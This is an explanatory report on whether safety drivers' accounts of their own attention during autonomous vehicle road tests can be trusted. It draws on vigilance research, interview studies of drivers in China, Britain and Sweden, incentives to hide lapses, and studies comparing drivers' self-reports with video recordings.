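# Can safety drivers' reports of their own attention be trusted? Checking human supervision in autonomous vehicle tests

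## What safety drivers do and what it means to say they were attentive

A safety driver is a person paid to watch an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle, while a company tests it on the road. Companies also call them operators, test drivers or autonomous specialists. Safety drivers sit inside the vehicle, usually behind the wheel. An onlooker would see them do little while the system is driving properly. If it can't handle a situation, they brake, accelerate or steer in its place, which is called a takeover.

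During a test, other road users' safety depends partly on one person's attention, and outsiders mostly learn about that attention from the driver or the company. A supervision claim is any statement by either of them that someone was attentively watching a test vehicle. Judging such a claim requires some idea of what the job demands, why people find it hard, and what "attentive" means.

### The job and the levels of automation

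*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of safety drivers at Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs a ride-hailing service without drivers. During a fully autonomous test mission, these specialists oversee the system and prepare to take control if a situation may be beyond its present abilities. They do not navigate, plan a path or control the car while the system is driving. They work for contractors, which Waymo calls transportation partners, and their training includes classroom teaching, practice on closed courses and defensive driving.

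Using driver assistance in a private car looks similar to safety driving, but the work is divided differently between car and driver. SAE International, a standards body for engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and Banks, Eriksson and colleagues tabulate who does what at each level in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver monitors the surroundings. From Level 3 upwards the system also does the monitoring, although a Level 3 car may still require the driver to take control. Private drivers also get less preparation than safety drivers. Banks and colleagues gave their participants only a short introduction to Autopilot, reasoning that buyers of new cars get no extra training at the point of sale. A safety driver has an employer, a training course and a rulebook,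 and watches software that may change from week to week.

Waymo classes its system as Level 4, meaning that it is designed to operate safely without relying on a human, but the company often tests it with a specialist on board. Favaro and colleagues point out that under the SAE standard, a system designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a person monitors it and intervenes. Because the level describes the design goal, the current software may still need that person on a particular street. Companies test because new software may contain faults that nobody has found, and the safety driver is there to catch those faults until the company has enough evidence to run the car without one.

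A safety driver in a Level 4 test vehicle is driven like a passenger but must supervise the car like a Level 2 driver. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) put 23 people in a prototype on a test track for three 17-minute rides, one manual, one at Level 2 and one at Level 3. For the Level 2 ride, the researchers told participants to supervise constantly and intervene if the system failed. For the Level 3 ride, they told them that the car would ask them in advance to take control. Participants rated themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), which has nine points from extremely alert to extremely sleepy. They rated themselves about 0.8 of a point sleepier after the Level 3 ride than after the manual ride. Ratings after the Level 2 ride did not clearly differ from those after manual driving,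 so having to supervise may help keep people alert, at least over 17 minutes.

### Why watching gets harder

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic demonstration. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had observers watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report an occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

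Psychologists still disagree about what declines. An observer may become less able to detect a signal, or may detect it as well as before but become more reluctant to respond. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss recent studies that attribute much of the decrement to this reluctance and to momentary lapses of attention. In a test vehicle, reluctance and poor detection would both show up as late braking.

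*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) argues that watching an automated car for hazards has the hallmarks of a vigilance task, since the driver waits a long time for something rare and unpredictable. In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) tested 28 people in a simulator, where each spent an hour steering by hand and an hour only monitoring. Eyelid closure and the brain activity that accompanies fatigue increased over time and were higher during monitoring. Yet when participants had to pick out cars parked partly in the lane, their accuracy stayed near 99% in both conditions. This offers limited reassurance about safety drivers, who may wait hours for an event that requires a takeover. Going by the paper's timings, a badly parked car appeared roughly every 35 to 40 seconds.

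Scanlon and colleagues also summarise a less reassuring result from an earlier 40-minute comparison by Greenlee and colleagues. Detection fell over time both in people who steered and in people who monitored, but only the monitoring group became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. Declines can appear sooner. The experiments in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* measured them during a driving-like task that lasted about 12 minutes. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real roads. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance tasks and those used to study vigilance in driving.

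Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has worked well so far. Banks and colleagues cite 1993 work by Parasuraman and colleagues showing that people who perceive a system as reliable monitor it less closely than they should. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, reports that Parasuraman and a later co-author, Manzey, found the effect in experts as well as novices, and found it resistant to training and instruction. If that holds for safety drivers, a company's description of its training course is weak evidence that its drivers keep checking.

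Evidence from another kind of supervision suggests that the habit of checking fades quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents that write code. Participants caught more hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank if they saw a correct result in between the failure and the defect. Reviewing code is very different from watching a street, but safety drivers also see mostly correct results.

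Waymo saw early on that people using its cars became complacent. In 2012 and 2013 the company, then a Google project, let employees who had not worked on the system use a freeway prototype that needed continuous monitoring. They had two hours of training and knew that cameras were recording them. Favaro and colleagues report that every participant was clearly inattentive at times, and that some slept at the wheel for extended periods. Incautious behaviour appeared in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of sessions under 15 minutes. The participants were not paid safety drivers, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a trained workforce would behave. The account also supports the company's argument for building cars that need no driver, although it is unflattering to the company.

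The two effects need different remedies. A break can help with fatigue from a long watch, but a rested driver may still trust the system too much after weeks of smooth driving. Better software may make matters worse. Favaro and colleagues note that some guidance allows less specialised training for drivers of late-stage prototypes, and warn that a more capable prototype leaves its driver with less to do.

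### Who makes the claim, and what the listener can check

A self-report is anything a safety driver says or writes about his or her own attention, alertness or conduct. Claims about supervision pass from one party to another, usually starting with what the driver tells a supervisor. Under the framework Favaro and colleagues recommend, drivers fill in a short online survey when they begin or resume overseeing the system, rating their sleepiness over the previous five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS). If the rating is 6 or more, the driver and the supervisor should consider an extra break. The supervisor can talk to the driver, look at the roster and, where the car has a suitable camera, compare the answer with the driver's face. Without a recording, no one can later inspect the five minutes the driver rated.

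Researchers can promise drivers confidentiality, choose the questions and fit the car with instruments, but they see only the people and trips in their study. Investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong, as happened when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. By then the driver has strong reasons to be careful about what they say, but investigators may be able to obtain video, vehicle data and phone records that no researcher would get.

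When a company tells a regulator or the public that its safety drivers were attentive, the claim usually covers many drivers at once. A regulator can ask for the underlying records if the law gives it that power, but a member of the public can do little more than compare the company's statements with each other and with published crash reports. Where a contractor employs the drivers, as at Waymo, a driver's report may pass through the contractor before the developer repeats it.

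The wording of a company's claim also matters. Much of the Waymo framework consists of recommendations, such as that employers *should* provide training or that supervisors *may* intervene. These describe a programme, so a reader who wants to know whether a driver was watching at a particular time needs a record from that time.

### Four claims inside one word

"The driver was attentive" can mean at least four things, each of which can be true while another is false.

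Saying that a driver was attentive can mean that their **eyes were on the road**, which video or an eye tracker can confirm or refute. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road when the car drove itself, compared with 75.4% when they drove. Those drivers had other tasks to do, so the gap may not apply to safety drivers, who are told to watch the road. Looking away is also not always neglect, because a good supervisor checks the mirrors and the system's display.

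**Awake.** Sleepiness comes in degrees. Evidence of it includes eyelid closure, brain activity, an observer's rating of the driver's face and body, and the driver's own rating. On the observer scale that Favaro and colleagues reproduce, eye closures of two seconds or longer suggest that a driver is very drowsy, and closures of over four seconds suggest extreme drowsiness. These measures can give different results. In the experiment by Scanlon and colleagues, eyelid closure was higher during monitoring than during manual steering, but participants' sleepiness ratings after each drive did not differ reliably.

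A driver can watch the road without thinking about it. *Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* distinguishes visual distraction, when the driver looks away from the road, from cognitive distraction, when the driver's mind is on something else. Cameras cannot observe thought directly, so researchers have to infer it from gaze patterns, missed or late responses to hazards, or what the driver tells them. Self-reports are therefore hardest to replace when the claim is that the driver's mind was on the task. Answering a simple prompt doesn't always show attention either. Railways have long used pedals or buttons that a train driver must press periodically, but drivers can learn to press them automatically while their vigilance is degraded, according to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026).

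Being attentive can mean being able to take over in time. The driver must notice the problem, understand that it requires action, know whether the car or the person is in control, and move. Favaro and colleagues cite research that treats understanding the need to act as a better guide to engagement than looking at a threat or holding the wheel. The time available can be very short. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and needs roughly 14 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the driver has less than two seconds to notice, decide and start braking. The most direct evidence of this ability comes from takeovers, whether in a planned test or in traffic, and an uneventful drive provides almost none.

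Banks and colleagues recorded a case that separates this claim from the other three. Twelve people each drove a Tesla with Autopilot on British roads for about 40 minutes. At some point, four of them were wrong about whether they or the car was driving. One driver, whose hands were hovering by the wheel, had switched Autopilot off with a small steering movement without noticing. On taking the wheel again, the driver said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it." This driver was awake, watching and engaged, but sincerely mistaken about who was steering.

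An invented example shows how some of the four claims can be true while others are false. A safety driver supervises an ADS on a ten-minute drive through a town. For most of the drive she watches the road and could brake at once, and all four claims hold. The table lists the exceptions.

| Time | What happens | Eyes on the road | Awake | Mind on the task | Able to take over in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
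| 3:00–3:02 | She checks on the display whether the ADS has detected a cyclist | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| 3:02–5:30 | She looks ahead and goes over a quarrel with her landlord | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| 5:30–5:36 | She reads a message on her phone | No | Yes | No | No |
| 7:00–7:04 | Her foot brushes a pedal and switches the ADS off; she thinks it is still steering | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
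| 8:40–8:43 | Her eyes close in a microsleep, which she does not notice | No | No | No | No |

She was awake for 99.5% of the drive, had her eyes on the road for 98% of it, and had her mind on the task for about 74%. She could have taken over for somewhere between 73% and 98% of the drive, depending on how badly the quarrel slowed her down, but an uneventful drive would not reveal the exact figure. The vehicle's log records no collision and one disengagement, a switch from automated to manual driving. Her employer could truthfully report that she watched the road 98% of the time, but that percentage does not show whether she could have responded in time if a child had run out at 8:41.

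### Lapses the driver chooses and lapses the driver misses

A lapse is a period in which the safety driver is not watching the road or could not respond in time, whether or not the driver notices. Reading a phone message and having a microsleep are both lapses. The driver can remember deciding to pick up the phone, but she has no memory of the microsleep to report.

Favaro and colleagues reproduce a taxonomy that helps classify such cases. It comes from the US-EU Bilateral ITS Technical Task Force's *A conceptual framework and taxonomy for understanding and categorizing driver inattention*, which aimed to give researchers the common definitions they lacked. The taxonomy treats inattention as a mismatch between where the driver's mental resources are going and what safe driving demands at that moment. Its two main branches are insufficient attention, where the driver is not alert enough overall,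 and misdirected attention, where the driver is alert but attending to the wrong thing, such as a phone. A microsleep belongs to the first branch, under sleep-related impairment.

The branches do not cleanly separate deliberate lapses from unintended ones. Brooding about a landlord is misdirected attention, but few people decide to brood, and many notice only after they have been doing it for some time. The same episode can also move from one branch to the other. Favaro and colleagues observe that drowsy drivers tend to seek stimulation in secondary tasks, so a driver may reach for a phone because she is struggling to stay awake. Footage would show her breaking a rule, even though the underlying problem might be a badly planned shift.

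Whether a lapse was deliberate affects how much a driver's honest answer can reveal. A driver who used a phone can admit it, though the risk of discipline gives a reason to conceal it. A driver who never noticed a lapse cannot report it, however honest they are. Company programmes may address one kind of lapse and largely leave out the other. The Waymo framework deals mostly with non-deliberate behaviour, so its existence is poor evidence that specialists keep off their phones. On fatigue, which the framework does cover, Favaro and colleagues write that vigilance can drop well before anyone notices feelings or signs of sleepiness, so a safety driver who reports feeling wide awake may be describing the feeling accurately while already missing things on the road.

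## Weighing what safety drivers say about their own attention

Safety drivers tend to describe their own attention far more favourably than research on vigilance suggests. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 of them in China. Nearly all said supervising an ADS took much more attention than driving, and few, if any, said their attention faded over time. They may have been right, but they may also have been protecting their jobs or have had lapses they never noticed. The interviews alone cannot show which explanation is correct, but it helps to know who the drivers were, what they risked by being candid, and what people in similar jobs have told other researchers.

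### What 26 drivers in China reported

Chu and colleagues held the interviews between March and July 2022, remotely because of the pandemic. They found participants through professional communities, social platforms, personal contacts and referrals from other participants, and deliberately included women and drivers from different companies. The 24 men and 2 women came from eight companies and had done the job for between six months and five and a half years. Seventeen were still employed and nine had left. Each received $30.

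Two researchers interviewed each driver for about an hour about their background, working practices, view of the technology, way of working with the vehicle, and well-being at work. To prepare the questions, two members of the research team had already watched safety drivers on the job. Drivers could refuse to answer. The researchers left out company names and gave only approximate ages and years of service so that employers could not easily identify anyone.

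Of the 26 drivers, 24 said they needed to pay much more attention when supervising than when driving by hand. Chu and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about whether attention declined over long periods. They first write that few drivers mentioned a decline, then that none did. One driver instead reported feeling more focused as a long drive went on, and another reported growing more tense. Drivers did admit to tiredness, and one described the work as very "brain-intensive" and exhausting by the end of the day.

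How drivers are selected for the job may have shaped the answers. One driver said about half of their training group failed the company's exams, so people who struggled to concentrate may never have become safety drivers. Recruiting interviewees through acquaintances can also bring in people who think alike, although people referred by a friend may speak more freely.

### Accounts from shuttles and buses

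Six bus drivers in Oxfordshire gave an even more positive account. In 2023 they supervised an automated minibus, first on a 12-minute loop of a business park and later on a 40-minute round trip to a railway station. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed all six towards the end of each period for *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*. The drivers worked in pairs and swapped places every hour or two. All of them said supervising the bus was never boring, and none reported trouble concentrating. They also said they felt less tired than after an ordinary bus shift.

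Flower and colleagues give reasons for caution. The drivers were proud to take part and keen to stay on for the second route, which may have encouraged them to give a positive account, and nobody compared their answers with objective measures such as takeover times. First Bus, which employed the drivers, led the project consortium, and the researchers' university was a member. The company that developed the ADS started as a subcontractor and later became a full partner. Project partners also contributed to the interview questions. One driver said "you might sometimes have a lapse of concentration", but only while arguing that the automated bus could be safer than a human.

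*Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings while people were working, which relies less on memory than an interview does. Eight shuttle operators in Linköping, Sweden, who do the same job as safety drivers, rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale every five minutes during the first and last hours of an afternoon shift. Most felt alert, but their sleepiness ratings rose by about one point over an hour. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the operators often skipped glances the researchers considered necessary.

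Ahlström and colleagues also followed the site's eight operators, one of them a replacement, for two months in 2023. Only about 1% of the sleepiness ratings before and after shifts reached 7, which means sleepy but able to stay awake without effort. The researchers call their results a best case because the employer had handpicked healthy and dedicated bus drivers, gave them sustainable schedules, and let them take short breaks when needed.

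American shuttle attendants sounded less comfortable. For *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, Fox and Martelaro (2025) observed and interviewed staff of a company that runs shuttles in several US cities. At one site, where traffic was complicated and manual interventions were frequent, attendants called the work mentally and physically fatiguing. Their seats lacked proper back support, and they had to keep twisting round to see outside. The paper does not include the number of people interviewed.

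TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, interviewed operators who step in when an automated vehicle needs manual control. According to its published summary, the operators said that long waits made it hard to stay alert. TaskUs has a commercial interest in how clients see this kind of work, and its summary gives no sample size and recommends better schedules, training and wellness programmes. The operators' account is slightly more credible because it is unflattering to them. However, they also provide roadside support, so some of the waiting may have been between call-outs rather than behind the wheel.

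The accounts suggest that people in these jobs admit to being tired more readily than to missing things. Drivers can blame tiredness on the shift or the seat, but inattention reflects on them.

### Why so few drivers reported a decline

Chu and colleagues suggest several reasons why their drivers' attention might have held up. If any of these reasons is right, drivers should have said certain things in interviews, and we can check some of these against what they said.

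The Chinese drivers had regular breaks and usually drove for no more than an hour at a time. If breaks kept them attentive, they should describe starting each stint alert and becoming less attentive towards the end, and drivers on longer stints should describe a larger decline. The Swedish ratings partly fit this pattern. Sleepiness rose within each hour but was not reliably higher in the last hour of the shift than in the first, so breaks may have reset it. The Chinese drivers described no such cycle. An hour is also long enough for vigilance to decline, since Mackworth's observers declined fastest in their first 30 minutes. Breaks also do not explain why some drivers felt their attention rise, though they might keep it steady.

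Another suggestion is that busy city streets kept the drivers alert. All 26 worked on urban roads, so the study has no comparison with quieter ones. If traffic made the difference, drivers on easier routes should report more trouble concentrating. But the Oxfordshire drivers reported no difficulty, either in the business park, which they considered a gentle place to drive, or on the longer route, which had a 40 mph section. Only one of them thought the longer route needed more concentration. Perhaps both routes were busy enough to hold their attention, as the park's main road carries about 14,000 vehicles a day. If not, the drivers' answers did not depend much on driving conditions.

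The drivers were also trained professionals who may have deliberately concentrated. If so, new drivers should find this harder than experienced ones. One driver did say that novices sometimes lose track of their surroundings, but Chu and colleagues do not compare answers by experience, and earlier research found automation complacency in experts as well as novices. Training also makes the answers harder to interpret, because it teaches drivers what a good safety driver is supposed to say. Chu and colleagues note that companies expected drivers to watch and judge the road in parallel with the ADS, so that reducing their attention would have been negligent. A driver who knows this has reason both to concentrate and not to admit any lapses.

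Personal danger is the explanation for drivers' attention that their own words support best. If fear keeps them alert, they should pay the most attention when the car seems least reliable, and less when it behaves well. One driver described a new software version with many strange problems, which made the drivers feel very unsafe and pay very close attention. Another prayed every morning to come home safely. The Oxfordshire drivers said they came to trust the bus more and took over less often for safety reasons, and one felt "a lot more relaxed" than usual, though still focused. But danger does not always keep people alert. Some of the Google employees in the early freeway trials that Favaro and colleagues describe fell asleep at the wheel, although they were not professional safety drivers.

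Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that the sensitivity of the work may have discouraged drivers from admitting that they had neglected their duties. If so, drivers would probably agree closely about their own attention and be franker about other people's failings, which is roughly what happened. Two-thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly, and some complained about engineers who sent out faulty software. But attentive drivers with bad employers would say the same things. A better test would be to compare the nine drivers who had left their jobs with the 17 who had not, because people who have left usually have less to lose. Chu and colleagues do not report the two groups' answers separately. Even drivers who had left may have been cautious if they hoped to join another developer, and 11 of the 26 had already worked for more than one.

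Finally, the drivers may have sincerely believed they were attentive when they were not. Their answers would then sound just like those of drivers who had been attentive.

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. Supervising a faulty car in city traffic sounds like hard work, and it is reasonable to believe 24 drivers who say it demanded a lot of attention. But someone can find a task very demanding and still get worse at it after half an hour, perhaps while feeling that they are trying harder. The interviews are therefore decent evidence that drivers found supervision demanding, but much weaker evidence that they kept noticing hazards.

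### The driver who waited to see what the car would do

One of the Chinese drivers admitted to breaking the rules. When the car acted strangely and no other cars were on the road, this driver sometimes waited to see what it would do before taking over. The driver knew that this was wrong and that the system might be recording it, and added, "I only do this on a few rare occasions out of curiosity."

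The admission suggests that confidentiality allowed some candour, but it was fairly safe to make. A driver who is curious about the car's behaviour is presumably watching it closely, so the story does not undermine a claim to be attentive. It may not describe a lapse if the driver could still have responded in time. Admitting to falling asleep would have been much more damaging, and Chu and colleagues report no such admission.

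The company may also want drivers to wait. Another driver's employer asked safety drivers to take over less quickly, because an immediate takeover hides what the car would have done. A third driver's manager, however, insisted on prompt takeovers and warned against testing the car's limits. In Oxfordshire, a driver watched the minibus go up on a kerb at a roundabout and did not take control at once, because the minibus usually corrected itself.

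A late takeover can therefore result from curiosity, company policy, trust in the system or inattention. A reader can't tell which from a log that records only when the takeover happened. Anyone asking a driver to explain a late takeover should first find out what instructions the company had given.

### What a driver risks by admitting a lapse

The companies in the Chinese study commonly judged their safety drivers by mileage, working hours and accident rate, and took accidents most seriously. None of these measures attention directly. A driver who looks at a phone for ten seconds without having an accident does no worse on any of them. Stopping early because of tiredness, however, may reduce a driver's mileage and hours. Eight of the 26 drivers said they would face punishment or even dismissal for an accident.

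Under some companies' rules, a driver's defence after a crash depends on having been attentive, which makes the driver's own account of his or her attention especially important. One driver said that a safety driver might bear less responsibility if the ADS had been driving, but not if he or she had been distracted, asleep, drinking water or using a phone. Another driver saw no safe option, because drivers who took over might share the blame for the accident and drivers who did not had failed to do their job.

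The law added to the pressure. Chinese traffic law at the time did not hold the vehicle responsible, so safety drivers were liable even for violations caused by the ADS. One driver explained that the company paid some compensation for a citation but could not restore the lost licence points. A poor record can also rule drivers out of other driving jobs. In Britain, the person who trained the Oxfordshire drivers said that they too remained legally responsible for the bus.

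Worry about their standing at work can make drivers less candid, even when they face no formal penalty. One Chinese driver avoided asking a manager simple questions for fear of seeming incompetent, and someone that cautious is unlikely to volunteer that they dozed off. At another company, experienced drivers took responsibility for accidents caused by new drivers they had trained, so colleagues also have a reason to keep quiet.

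A contractor that employs safety drivers wants to keep its client, so it may not welcome a report that one of them was inattentive, and the driver may realise this. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* names Transdev as the employer of test drivers for Waymo. This possible motive is not evidence that Transdev or any other contractor has discouraged or withheld such reports.

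Penalties such as dismissal give drivers a reason to watch the road, but also a reason to say they watched it even when they didn't. Drivers at a strict company may therefore be more attentive than those at a lenient one, but their self-reports may be less informative.

Fear of injury is different, because it gives drivers a reason to pay attention without giving them more reason to hide a lapse. In August 2026 TechCrunch reported on test-driver injuries using data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, relays its finding that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. According to BGR, Transdev reported 11 injuries for 2025, and one driver in Phoenix was unable to work for more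 than 150 days after the car braked for no clear reason.

Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* adds that injuries rose significantly as the companies drove more test miles. All three outlets rely on TechCrunch's report, so they do not corroborate one another. Without the number of drivers or miles, we cannot tell from the count how likely a driver is to be hurt, or whether the work has become more dangerous per mile.

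The injuries make it easier to believe drivers who say the job is tense, but they are weaker evidence that drivers keep their eyes on the road. Current Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars braked hard for obstacles that weren't there, and watching the road gives little warning of such stops. A driver who expects them may be nervous throughout a shift and still miss a pedestrian.

### When it pays to admit a lapse

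A simple model shows how these incentives might affect a driver who has noticed a lapse and is deciding whether to tell the company. Let *r* be the cost to the driver of reporting it, *p* the chance that the company will find out anyway, and *c* the penalty for having concealed it. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *c*. If the driver cares only about these costs, reporting pays when

*r* < *p* × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *r*/*c*.

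Suppose a driver loses $200 in pay for reporting a glance at a phone, but $10,000 if caught concealing it, perhaps by losing the job. Reporting costs the driver less on average when the chance of being caught is above 200/10,000, or 2%. Silence costs an average of $100 if that chance is 1% and $500 if it is 5%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the company's response. All the amounts are invented.

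| What happens to a driver who reports | Cost of reporting | Penalty for concealment | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses a day's pay | $200 | $10,000 | 2% |
| Loses several weeks' pay | $2,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| Loses the job, as if caught concealing | $10,000 | $10,000 | No chance is high enough |

A company that dismisses drivers for any lapse, reported or not, gives them no financial reason to report one. It can make reporting worthwhile by reducing the penalty for lapses that drivers report, raising the penalty for concealment, or increasing the chance that concealed lapses are discovered. Drivers respond to the chance of discovery they believe they face, so a check they have never heard of will not encourage them to report.

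The model is hard to apply to the Chinese drivers because Chu and colleagues do not report what would have happened to a driver who admitted a lapse that had no consequences. The punishments the drivers described were for accidents, which a company would usually learn about even if the driver said nothing.

A small example from the Swedish study fits the model. The operators took an alcohol test before every shift, so they knew their employer might discover any drinking. Over two months, two of them reported a total of three occasions when they drank within 12 hours of a shift, and no test came back positive. Nobody knows how many drinks went unreported. The high chance of discovery may have encouraged the two operators to be open, but they may also have seen little harm in admitting to a drink that had worn off by the morning.

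The model also leaves out some motives for admitting a lapse. Some people value honesty or want to help, and others may enjoy telling the story. The driver who delayed takeovers told the researchers about it, even though hiding a lapse in a confidential interview carries practically no penalty and, under the model, even slight embarrassment should keep a driver silent.

The model does not cover lapses that drivers never notice, such as microsleeps. Drivers could not report these even if reporting carried no penalty.

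## Comparing self-reports with recordings

A recording can sometimes show whether a driver who claims to have been attentive is right, which an interview cannot do. Several research teams have filmed people driving and compared the footage with what they said about themselves. Most participants were ordinary motorists, who had much less to lose by being honest than a safety driver does, so their errors give a rough idea of how much self-reports can miss when nobody's job depends on them.

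### A year of driving and twelve minutes of video

*How Reliable Are Drivers' Statements About Their Engagement in Non-Driving-Related Tasks?* (Petzoldt, Eisele and Feinauer, 2025) used data from SHRP 2, a US study that filmed the everyday driving of about 3,400 people between 2010 and 2013. A questionnaire asked participants how often in the past 12 months they had done other things while driving, such as using a phone, eating, putting on makeup, reading or smoking. They could answer never, rarely, sometimes or often.

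Petzoldt and colleagues selected 144 drivers, 36 for each answer, from three age groups: 16 to 19, 35 to 49 and 65 to 84. They left out each driver's first 20 trips, to let them settle in, and any recording shorter than five minutes. They then picked 120 six-second clips per driver at random from the remaining footage and noted every non-driving task they could see. This gave 17,280 clips, but only 12 minutes of video for each driver.

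| Driver's answer | Drivers | Median number of tasks seen per driver | Total seen in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 36 | 6.5 | 359 |
| Rarely | 36 | 6.0 | 412 |
| Sometimes | 36 | 19.0 | 832 |
| Often | 36 | 21.5 | 956 |

Drivers who reported doing non-driving tasks more often did more of them, but the four answers distinguished only two groups. Drivers who said "never" behaved much like those who said "rarely", and those who said "sometimes" were similar to those who said "often". Of the 36 drivers who said "never", 27 did non-driving tasks in their clips, including one who did so 41 times.

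The correlation between the answers and the observed behaviour was 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two ranked drivers identically. It was weaker among middle-aged drivers (0.30) than among young and old drivers (just under 0.50). Petzoldt and colleagues also built a statistical model that predicted drivers' behaviour from their answers and age group. It accounted for about 22% of the variation between drivers (adjusted R-squared 0.22).

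The random choice of clips explains little of the remaining 78%. The average driver did something else in about 18 of the 120 clips, and another random sample of that driver's clips would typically change the count by about four. The spread between drivers was much larger, at about 18 clips.

The question itself was probably a bigger problem. Petzoldt and colleagues call it highly problematic because it groups very different activities together, offers vague answers and relies on people's memory of a whole year. Two drivers who do something equally often may choose different answers, such as "sometimes" and "often". "Never" is less vague, but a driver who chooses it may not have counted sipping coffee.

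### Why the answers work better for groups

The model's figures show why self-reports can describe a group fairly well but an individual badly. Drivers who said "often" did something else in about 17 more clips, on average, than drivers of the same age who said "never". But individual drivers typically differed from the model's prediction by about 16 clips, judging by the overall spread and the R-squared. The likely error for one driver is therefore about as large as the average difference between those who said "often" and those who said "never".

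Some drivers do more than their answers suggest and others do less, so many of these errors cancel out in a group average. With 36 drivers, the typical error in the average shrinks by a factor of six, the square root of 36, to fewer than three clips. A researcher can therefore be confident that the "often" group does more than the "never" group while knowing little about any one driver.

Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. The median driver in the "never" group did 6.5 non-driving tasks, and recruiting more such drivers would not bring that figure to zero. A company that surveys 200 safety drivers may get a stable average, but if all of them understate their lapses for fear of dismissal, the average will be too low. Self-reports are safer for comparing groups, such as day and night shifts, provided both groups have the same reasons to understate their lapses.

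### What a clean sample can prove

The nine drivers who said "never" and had clean clips may have been telling the truth, but 120 clips are too few to establish it. Suppose a driver is distracted 1% of the time, so that each randomly chosen clip has a 1% chance of showing it. The chance that a single clip is clean is 0.99, and the chance that 120 independent clips are all clean is

0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30.

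Nearly one such driver in three would appear never to be distracted. The same calculation for other drivers gives these results.

| Share of time distracted | Chance that all 120 clips are clean |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 55% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 2.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

A clean sample is therefore good evidence that a driver is distracted less than 5% of the time, but poor evidence about smaller amounts. On a six-hour shift, 1% is about three and a half minutes, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel three kilometres. The calculation somewhat understates what clips can catch, because a six-second clip also shows tasks that overlap only part of it. A clean sample makes a driver's claim of never using a phone more likely to be true but cannot prove it, while a single clip of phone use would disprove it.

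### Asking about the last half hour

People should remember a drive they have just finished better than a year of driving. Kreusslein, Schleinitz and Schumacher tested this in *What You See Is What You Get?* with 94 drivers recruited in Germany in spring 2017. They told the drivers that the study compared camera systems, so that nobody would avoid distractions on purpose. The cameras stayed in the cars for three days. The researchers interviewed drivers by telephone after a trip of at least 30 minutes, and again in person when they removed the cameras.

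Each interview covered the last 30 minutes of a trip. The interviewer first asked an open question about what the driver had been doing, then asked about any of 17 listed activities the driver had not mentioned. Technical faults reduced the sample to 86 drivers and 154 videos, and the researchers dropped two activities the cameras could not show clearly. They checked only whether each activity occurred in a video, not how many times.

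| Activity | Videos that showed it | Driver reported it | Driver reported it, but the video did not show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Using the radio or other built-in devices | 75 | 58 | 50 |
| Hands-free calls | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Reading text messages | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Writing text messages | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Hand-held phoning | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Grooming, such as wiping the nose | 147 | 19 | 0 |
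| Changing clothes, including putting on glasses | 67 | 6 | 7 |

The share of instances that drivers reported ranged from about 9% for changing clothes to 100% for smoking. Kreusslein and colleagues give an average of 50% across the 15 activities, but this counts smoking, which appeared in four videos, as heavily as grooming, which appeared in 147. When every observed instance counts equally, the share is 38% (229 of 595).

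The researchers conclude that interviews are a valid way to study activities that drivers do consciously or that the law prohibits. That seems generous, because the perfect score for smoking is based on four videos, and drivers mentioned only half of their texting (writing messages) and a quarter of their hand-held calls.

Petzoldt and Utesch had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Trying to Validate Subjective Reports with Naturalistic Driving Data*, a pilot study of 15 people who shared an instrumented van. Right after a drive, participants filled in a questionnaire about what they had done in the last 30 minutes and for how long. The researchers planned to compare the answers statistically with the video, but dropped the plan because the answers and the video coding often described different things. They concluded that such reports may show what drivers believe they are doing, but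 should not be used to measure distraction.

### Forgetting, misunderstanding and concealment

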